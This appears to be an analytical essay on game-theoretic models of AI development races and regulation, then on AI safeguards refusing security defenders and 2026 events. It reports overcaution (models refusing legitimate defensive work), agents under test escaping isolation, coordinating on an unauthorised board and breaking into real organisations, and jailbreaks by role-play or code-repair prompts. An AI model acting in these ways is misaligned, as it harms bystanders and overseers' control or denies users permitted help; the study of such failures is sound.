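The teams in this model do not work out the best strategy. They copy teams that are doing well. Imagine 100 teams that all race one another. From time to time a team with average earnings *f*₁ compares itself with a randomly chosen team that earns *f*₂, and copies its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁))).

The number *β* sets how strongly teams respond to a difference in earnings. A team has a one-half chance of copying another team that earns the same, and the chance rises as the other team earns more by comparison. Very occasionally a team tries a strategy at random.

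Between these experiments, copying eventually makes all the teams alike. The population will spend most of its time playing SAFE if a lone SAFE team is more likely to convert an UNSAFE population than the other way round. In a large population, this is true when SAFE would earn more than UNSAFE if half the teams played each:

*B*/(2*W*) + 0 > (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/(2*W*)).

Multiplying both sides by 2*W*/*B* gives 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), so imitation selects SAFE when

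*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For SAFE to be better for everyone, two SAFE teams only have to earn more than two UNSAFE ones. That requires 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

With *s* = 1.5, imitation selects SAFE only when the risk is above about 0.78, but all teams would do better if they all played SAFE whenever the risk is above about 0.33. Between these values, competition leads the teams to play UNSAFE. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and it is where regulation can help.

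Below a risk of 0.33, the teams also end up playing UNSAFE, but there it is better for them. At a risk of 0.1, a rule that made every team play SAFE would cut earnings from 67.5 to 50 per round, a loss of about a quarter. Such a rule is over-regulation, a form of overreach. Unlike an immune system that attacks harmless bacteria, the regulator has correctly identified the teams that skip precautions, but it wrongly believes that they are doing harm.

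The dilemma zone grows with the number of teams. With five teams, imitation selects SAFE only when the risk is above 0.94, because a single UNSAFE team can take the prize from all the others. The zone's lower limit stays at 0.33.

When the prize is too distant to matter, competition can instead make teams too cautious. Suppose each team earns 2 per round, precautions cost 1, and nobody monitors the teams. Everyone does better playing UNSAFE when the risk is below 0.5. But a team that starts with SAFE and then copies its rival's last move can displace UNSAFE teams once the risk is above 0.25. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. The precautions in this example cost half a team's income, and the calculation leaves out any benefit to people they might protect.

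### Why the model rewards speed

Two teams that both play UNSAFE share the same prize of 10,000 as two that both play SAFE, but they win it in 67 rounds instead of 100, so they earn more per round.

To test this assumption, we did our own calculation with the prize counted once per race, and the result changes. If we ignore the small profits and the cost of precautions, SAFE is better for everyone at any risk above zero, so over-regulation cannot occur. Imitation selects SAFE when the risk is above two thirds.

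Counting earnings per round makes sense if a team that finishes early can start another project of equal value, but it makes less sense if the prize can be won only once, such as a permanent lead in AI. Getting a useful technology sooner is still worth something, since a new medicine may save lives in the meantime. But in the model, a prize is worth one and a half times as much if it arrives a third sooner, and the case for tolerating risk depends on that assumption.

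### Punishment and reward

Han, Pereira and colleagues added teams that punish in a follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). A punisher always plays SAFE. If its rival plays UNSAFE, the punisher slows the rival down from the next round on, but also loses some of its own speed. In practice, a punisher might report misconduct to the authorities or refuse to collaborate. This is policing by peers, as when honeybee workers eat one another's eggs.

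Even very wasteful punishment can help in the dilemma zone. If punishing reduces both teams' speeds by 1, the punisher stops completely and the UNSAFE team slows from 1.5 to 0.5. The UNSAFE team still wins, but it needs about 198 rounds, so it earns much less per round. Punishers can then displace UNSAFE teams when the risk is above about 0.60, instead of 0.78. If punishment stops both teams completely, that threshold falls to 0.33 and the dilemma disappears. In most other models of cooperation, punishment works only if the punisher loses much less than the offender.

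Over-regulation occurs when punishment slows the punisher a little and its rival a lot. If a SAFE team gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 from an UNSAFE rival, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the SAFE team wins the race. Punishers can then displace UNSAFE teams even when the risk is very low and speed would have benefited everyone. The punishment that works best in the dilemma zone therefore does the most damage when the risk is below that zone.

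Han and colleagues also tried rewards. A rewarder always plays SAFE and gives up some speed to make a SAFE rival faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Let *g* be the speed that the rival gains minus the speed that the rewarder loses. Rewarders can displace UNSAFE teams when

*p* > 1 − (1 + *g*)/(3*s*).

If a rewarder gives up 1.5 of its own speed to add 3 to its rival's, this limit is about 0.44. This assumption is generous because two such teams would each move at two and a half times the normal SAFE speed.

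Rewarders remain rare, because SAFE teams that accept rewards without giving any always do better. This is also why rewards did not cause over-regulation. When the risk is low, ordinary SAFE teams replace the rewarders, and UNSAFE teams then replace the ordinary SAFE teams.

In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduced UNSAFE play at least as much as rewards. Rewards did better only when giving them slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient far more. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high.

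### Binding pledges

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to reduce unsafe development without first measuring the risk. Before each race, a team can offer to pledge that it will play SAFE. The pledge takes effect only if both teams agree to it. If a team then breaks its pledge, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. Nobody punishes a team that refuses to pledge.

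Teams could pledge or refuse to pledge. Those that pledged either kept the pledge, kept it and also punished cheaters, or cheated by playing UNSAFE. Those that refused played either SAFE or UNSAFE. The model again had 100 teams, 100 steps, a prize of 10,000 and *s* = 1.5. Punishment reduced a cheater's speed by 1 and the punisher's own speed by either 0.3 or 1.

Teams that refused to pledge and played UNSAFE took over when the risk was low. At intermediate risks, teams that kept their pledges and punished cheaters won. When the risk was high, most teams played SAFE without a pledge. When punishing set the punisher back only a little, pledges prevented the over-regulation that punishment alone had caused. When it set the punisher back a lot, pledges made the dilemma zone safer than punishment alone did, though some cheaters survived. An institution that slowed cheaters by 1 or by 0.5 produced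 similar results.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares three policies over a range of speeds and risks. Without sanctions, UNSAFE play prevails throughout the dilemma zone. Sanctioning every UNSAFE team reduces such play in the dilemma zone, but also where it is beneficial. Sanctioning only teams that break a pledge reduces UNSAFE play in the dilemma zone without reducing beneficial risk-taking.

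This works because a team willing to pledge plays UNSAFE when its rival refuses. A pledger and an UNSAFE refuser therefore earn the same when they meet, and differ only in what they earn against their own kind. At a risk of 0.6, two pledgers earn 50 each, minus the small cost of arranging the pledge, while two refusers earn 30 each. At a risk of 0.1, the refusers earn 67.5 each and do better. Ignoring that small cost, pledgers win whenever SAFE is better for all the teams, and refusers win whenever UNSAFE is better.

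Punishment is still necessary to deter cheaters, but pledgers limit refusers by racing them just as recklessly, rather than by punishing them.

### Harm to people outside the race

All these results include only what the teams earn. The 2020 paper states that the risk from AI falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively. That may be true of a product whose failure ruins its maker. But when a company sells a faulty self-driving system, the company loses money, and pedestrians who neither developed nor used the system may be killed.

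The 2019 paper tested a version in which a disaster also hurt SAFE rivals. Neither limit for a short race changed, which is not surprising because there are no SAFE rivals to hurt when every team is UNSAFE, and a SAFE team that has lost to an UNSAFE one has only its small profits at stake. The test did not include anyone outside the race.

The following calculation, which is an addition to the model, includes them. Suppose a disaster costs outsiders *h* times the prize. Two UNSAFE teams together earn (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* per round, while outsiders lose an average of *phB*/*W*. Two SAFE teams together earn *B*/*W* and harm nobody. SAFE is therefore better overall when 1 > (1 − *p*)*s* − *ph*, or

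*p* > (*s* − 1)/(*s* + *h*).

This assumes that faster races do not make disasters more frequent. If each race carries the same risk and teams start a new one as soon as the last ends, disasters happen *s* times as often, and the limit becomes (*s* − 1)/(*s*(1 + *h*)). The table uses *s* = 1.5.

| Outsiders' loss as a multiple of the prize (*h*) | Risk above which SAFE is better overall | The same limit if faster races bring more frequent disasters |
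|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If outsiders lose five times the prize, the limit falls from 0.33 to about 0.08. Imitation still selects SAFE only above 0.78, because outsiders' losses do not affect what the teams earn. The dilemma zone therefore grows, leaving much less room for over-regulation.

Outsiders can also benefit from AI. If they gain five times the prize when development succeeds and lose five times the prize in a disaster, the limit in the first version of the calculation is about 0.21. Someone who expects large public benefits can therefore still worry about over-regulation, but has to weigh those benefits against the public's losses.

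Harm to outsiders is a serious problem for voluntary pledges. At a risk of 0.2, two UNSAFE teams together earn 20 more per round than two SAFE ones, so both prefer not to pledge. If *h* is 5, outsiders lose an average of 100 per round, but nobody punishes the teams because neither has pledged. Not punishing teams that refuse to pledge prevents over-regulation when a disaster hurts only the developer, but it allows too much risk when others bear most of the harm.

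### Who would refuse to pledge?

Every team in the pledge model faces the same risk and gains the same speed by skipping precautions. Real developers differ, and those that expect to gain most from speed or underestimate their own risk would have the strongest reason to refuse the pledge. For example, a team that estimated its risk at 0.2 when it was really 0.6 would refuse a pledge that was in its interest.

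Pledgers who are ready to race also deter only some refusers. A team too far ahead to be caught has little to fear from rivals that drop their precautions. The model covers only pledges between two teams, and Han and colleagues left agreements among larger groups to future work. If ten developers agree to play SAFE and an eleventh refuses, the ten must either let it win or abandon their precautions too.

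### Can anyone know the risk in advance?

A regulator that wanted to punish teams only in the dilemma zone would need to know both *p* and *s* before the race ended. Han and colleagues doubt that a regulator could know them early on. They cite David Collingridge's 1980 argument that the effects of a technology are hard to predict until people use it widely, by which time it is hard to control.

With pledges, no regulator has to estimate the risk, but the teams still need some way to discover which strategy is better. In the model, they learn by copying one another over many races, including races that end in setbacks. This is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. If the risk were 0.1, ten UNSAFE races would pass without a disaster about a third of the time. Yet that risk is already too high if outsiders lose five times the prize. If the first disaster were severe enough, the teams might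 never run another race in which to use what they learned.

### Newer models

Later models have changed some of these assumptions. Han describes work by Cimpeanu and colleagues in which a few developers have far more connections and influence than the rest. This greatly reduced both the dilemma and the need for regulation.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that makes a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both. Weak regulation can make the final product less safe than no regulation, but setting a minimum for both companies can avoid this. So a rule can fail because it is too weak or covers the wrong companies, as well as because it is too strict.

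The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* points out that most existing models assume the winner takes everything and leave out the social setting of AI development. Developers might share safety tests or look for faults in one another's systems. They might also agree to share very large profits with the public, which would leave less to gain by winning.

### Experiments with people

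In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar game online. Choosing UNSAFE moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player ahead at the end won a prize. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that depended on how often they had chosen UNSAFE. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

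The researchers had planned in advance to test whether people would play UNSAFE less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60. They found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played SAFE, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to choose UNSAFE more often, but this link was statistically clear only when the analysis included first-round choices. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so they need repeating. If the link between being behind and choosing UNSAFE holds, developers that are behind may be among the most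 likely to refuse a pledge.

People's behaviour changed much less sharply with risk than a model of strong imitation predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for this game, such a model predicts UNSAFE play 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the data more closely by assuming much weaker imitation and more random behaviour, but they chose those settings to fit the results. If real developers behave more like these players than like the model, exact limits such as 0.33 and 0.78 are a poor guide to when they will take risks. The experiment did not include punishment, pledges or harm to outsiders, so it did not test over-regulation.

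### Experiments with AI agents

Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the two-player race. In the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People's play also varied more. A computer analysis sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. The human players produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two.

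A model can choose a valid move without understanding the game. The researchers checked this in detail with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

The wording of the prompt also affected how agents responded to their position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano agents in last place chose UNSAFE 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those in the lead. When the prompt gave the company's executive a high tolerance for risk, leaders chose UNSAFE more often than agents in last place, at 63 per cent compared with 50 per cent. Pham and colleagues describe their results as exploratory, and agents whose choices change this much with the prompt are a poor substitute for real AI companies.

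## AI safeguards that refuse legitimate security defenders

The race models can't show how often a real safeguard stops people who do no harm. Security specialists have provided some direct evidence for AI models by recording cases in which a model refused to help them defend a computer system. In these cases the suppressor is an AI developer and the lower-level units are its users, so this evidence is only an analogy for controlling developers. A developer often has to judge a stranger from a few lines of text, whereas a regulator could inspect a company and question its staff.

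### Why attack and defence look alike

Intruders often install a persistence mechanism, which restarts their malicious software whenever the computer restarts. A defender who wants to remove one and an attacker who wants to build one may use the same words to ask an AI model how it works. Defenders also take malicious software apart, scan their own networks for weaknesses and test exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Whether this work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission, and the text of a request is poor evidence of either.

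AI developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. Some also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Defenders and attackers can send identical requests, so a safeguard that relies only on wording will either refuse some defenders or help some attackers.

### Requests from a student competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured such refusals in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 requests, all from defenders, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

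The researchers labelled refusals by searching the responses for phrases such as "I'm unable to". They counted flat refusals, deflections and uselessly vague answers all as refusals. By this measure, the models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent.

The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8 per cent, for system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into). It was 34.3 per cent for analysing malicious software, 22.7 per cent for assessing vulnerabilities and zero for analysing logs. The researchers also compared requests with and without certain features, such as attack words from a list of 11 that included "exploit" and "payload".

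| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack word | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement of authority, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A statement of authority, among requests with an attack word | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Requests containing attack words were therefore refused 2.72 times as often as those without them. But judging from the percentages, only about 118 requests contained such words, and they account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. Only about ten of the 118 also stated the user's authority, so the 50 per cent refusal rate for that group is based on roughly five refusals.

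Individual words also predicted refusals poorly. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a statement of authority ranked refused requests above answered ones 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A program that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning did so 83 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models react to a request's overall resemblance to harmful ones. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, gives vocabulary a larger role than that result supports.

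Students who said they had permission may have made riskier requests. To check, the researchers removed those statements and kept the tasks the same, and refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. They suggest that a claim of permission may signal that a request is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims that attackers make. Anyone can type such a claim, so there is good reason not to rely on it, but that doesn't justify refusing honest users more often for making it.

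The study probably overcounts refusals because its search phrases included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", so a helpful answer about a potentially malicious file could count as a refusal. Such errors seem most likely in answers about malicious software and exploits, where the study found some of its highest refusal rates. Three of the researchers read a sample of 200 responses and judged 35 per cent to be refusals, compared with 50 per cent for the phrase search. The researchers describe their published rates as upper bounds.

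All three models date from 2024, and developers have since released much more capable ones with different safeguards, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells evaluations of AI models and might benefit if developers followed their advice to measure false refusals.

A more basic limit is that the study included no malicious requests, so it estimates how often the models refuse defenders but not how often they would refuse attackers. Llama, which refused the fewest defenders, might also help the most attackers. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result, so we don't know whether refusals affected how well the teams defended their systems.

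### Complaints and refusals in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and complaints started almost at once. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that the model was refusing customers' harmless questions. Anthropic had warned of this, but said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom probably never ask about security. If one session in 20 concerned a sensitive subject, the safeguards could interrupt nearly all of those and still stay below 5 per cent overall.

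Later that month Anthropic added a stricter classifier, after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. it-daily's *False Positives* describes C, C++ and Rust programmers whose requests Fable blocked or passed to an older model when their files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". Both are ordinary programming terms, and "unsafe" is a Rust keyword.

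The most detailed first-hand account comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* confirms that the safeguards check everything Fable reads, including files, so a defender's evidence can trigger a block even when the question is harmless.

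The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. With AI, they did in hours what would usually take days, so the refusals do not seem to have delayed them for long. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, points out that Hugging Face runs such models as part of its business and that most organisations could not have switched so easily. Bianco works for Cisco Talos, which sells help with security incidents. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

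Hugging Face, like other users whom one developer refuses, could also try another developer's model. If a central authority wrongly ordered a developer to stop, that developer would have no such alternative. The same error rate could therefore do more damage under central control of developers.

### Why developers accept false refusals

Attackers do misuse commercial models. The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* describes an espionage campaign, apparently connected to China, whose operators used role-play to deceive Claude. A weaker source, the anonymous wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, attributes a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies to one person using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. That person reportedly took hundreds of millions of citizens'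 records.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should still reach only low-risk material. For Fable 5 it made the margin larger than in any earlier release so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. If one missed attack can do enormous damage, a developer can reasonably accept many false refusals to prevent it.

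How much harm a refusal prevents also depends on what an attacker could do without the model. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it probably prevents little harm, and it interrupts programmers more often. Refusal is much easier to justify when a model can do a task that no freely available model can. Bianco argues that downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, there are fewer such tasks than there used to be.

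Fable's refusals also hinder users less than they may seem to, because Anthropic's apps by default pass a blocked security request to Opus 4.8, which often answers it, though it is less capable and has its own safeguards. Anthropic does not charge for security requests that it blocks before Fable answers, but it does charge for those it blocks in biology and two other areas, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. This implies that its classifiers have a higher false positive rate for security.

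### Wider access for verified defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI now give some defenders models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Only selected organisations can use it, mainly through a programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the programme grew in June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Defenders can also apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program for Opus. Anthropic has said only that it plans to consider ways of opening up access to Fable for defensive work.

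OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue offers the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level security guardrails. Daybreak Red offers a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for checking that exploits work and doing more advanced vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that the programme includes thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations.

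These programmes still exclude many people with honest reasons to ask about security. OpenAI says Daybreak is for "qualified enterprise customers and cybersecurity practitioners", which may not cover students like those in the competition. When the US government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 in June, a set of US organisations got it back before foreign partners did. A small business may not think of applying until an attack has begun. Verification is also unlikely to help a programmer whose code contains the word "unsafe", because that programmer may not be a security defender at all.

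OpenAI has tried to reach some of these organisations. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that the company has committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months, prioritising defenders who have few resources. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes another route, in which security companies build the models into their own products and services. Organisations that can afford these products can then benefit without needing approval themselves.

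### Which remedies reduce both kinds of error?

Anthropic's larger safety margin only moves the classifiers' threshold, as in the model of immune detection, so it stops more attackers but also refuses more defenders. Relaxing the classifiers for everyone would help both groups.

Verifying users can reduce both errors because it adds information that a request's wording lacks. Campbell recommends that developers build authorisation into the system instead of relying on what users type. A verified account is harder to fake than a typed claim, and malicious requests should be much rarer among verified users. It therefore makes sense to refuse those users less often.

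But under the threshold model, verification could lead to more refusals for honest users who remain unverified. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious, that answering one does 200 times as much harm as refusing an honest user, and that *γ*, the measure of discrimination, is 10. The best policy then refuses about 30 per cent of honest requests, or roughly 3,000, and answers about five malicious ones. Now suppose that half of the honest requests come from users who pass verification and are never refused, and that no attacker passes. Malicious requests are now twice as common among the rest, so the best refusal rate for honest unverified users rises to about 37 per cent. Total false refusals still fall to about 1,800, and the number of malicious requests answered falls by half.

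That calculation depends on keeping attackers out. If three of the 100 malicious requests came from verified users, the models would answer slightly more malicious requests than before but still refuse far fewer honest ones. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans stronger checks to stop unauthorised people from joining. Stricter checks may turn away more honest applicants, and they would not catch a trusted insider like the one the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

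Campbell and colleagues also want developers to learn from false refusals and take more of a conversation into account. Both changes could help safeguards tell honest requests from malicious ones for people without verified accounts, including programmers who work on ordinary code. To check, a developer would have to test each new safeguard on both kinds of request, because refusals could also fall if the safeguard had only become more lenient overall.

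Passing blocked requests to a weaker model makes each mistaken block less harmful without changing the classifier's accuracy, much as a mild immune response does less damage when it hits healthy tissue. In the threshold model, less harmful mistakes justify accepting more of them, so a developer with a good fallback could reasonably block more requests. But the fallback is little help to a defender whose task the weaker model can't do or also refuses.

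## Competition, restrictions and calls for a slowdown among US AI developers in 2026

Because AI developers compete, a defender refused by one model can turn to another, but a developer that slows down to make its systems safer may lose business to others that don't. The firms are the lower-level units here, and before 2026 the US government had done little to police how they competed on safety.

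### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. It used to include a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change that month under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

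The new policy is the clearest evidence from 2026 that competition can weaken a precaution, because it makes the precaution depend on how close the rivals are. But a weaker promise doesn't show that any particular system became less safe. Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior staff at several developers signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. The signatories know their companies well, but blaming competition is also a convenient way to excuse their employers.

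### Break-ins by AI systems under test

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face later had trouble getting commercial models to analyse the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

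Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the first in April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in September. That month an OpenAI model also exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, according to Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026).

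Competition may have contributed to these incidents, but a monopolist could have made the same reported mistakes. Any developer testing whether its model can hack has to give it realistic targets, and any developer can leave a connection open by mistake. To show that competition was to blame, an investigator would need evidence such as records showing that a launch date led managers to refuse a request for more time to check the isolation.

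Competition could still raise the risk less directly. When several companies develop similar abilities, each has to run its own dangerous tests, and each can make the same mistake. Despite the competition, OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th.

The break-ins are therefore strong evidence that developers could not reliably contain their own systems, but much weaker evidence about why. Those harmed included organisations that had no part in the tests, and the basic race model leaves out this kind of loss.

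### Two restrictions in June

The US government had begun to intervene a month before the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump | Told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to powerful models |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model |
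| 12 June | Anthropic | Disabled both models for all customers |
| 26 June | Commerce Department | Lifted the requirement for selected users of Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI | Limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce Department | Withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide |

Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed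 up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a licence requirement under different powers. He used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the legal grounds as a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) adds that Lutnick was worried about China, Russia and other countries of concern.

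The requirement was meant to keep the models from a few countries' intelligence services, but it covered foreigners everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including American customers.

### What evidence did the government have?

The letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

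The Amazon researchers had reported this technique. In one case it also led Fable to show how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested reproduced that exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was judging its own product and had a large commercial interest in the result.

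A month later, Jeffrey Kessler gave the government's account. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. When a member of Congress asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler answered that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that another part of the department makes such assessments. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

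Several other explanations circulated. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without White House permission. Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Lawfare reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order as vindicating his earlier break with Anthropic.

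Anthropic argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. If every model has some narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic suspects, finding one doesn't help separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A regulator would need to know how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do that other tools do not. After the suspension, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale to measure this, along with how many kinds of attack a jailbreak permits, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

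### Why the suspension ended

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, referring to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

By then Anthropic had trained the stricter classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. The law firm Steptoe lists further conditions for Fable's return, including that Anthropic coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

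It is hard to tell how much safer Fable had become. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less than the promises of cooperation.

The harms are also hard to measure. Customers lost access to Fable for about 18 days, and security specialists lost access to Mythos for two weeks or longer. Some of the Anthropic employees who built and maintained the models were foreign nationals, so the order could also have interrupted safety work until the exemption on 26 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) cites critics who thought the suspension gave Chinese developers time to catch up. A second Lawfare article argues that it damaged trust abroad, and notes that the Japanese company Sakana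 advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. The advertisement shows that Sakana saw an opportunity, but it doesn't show how many customers left.

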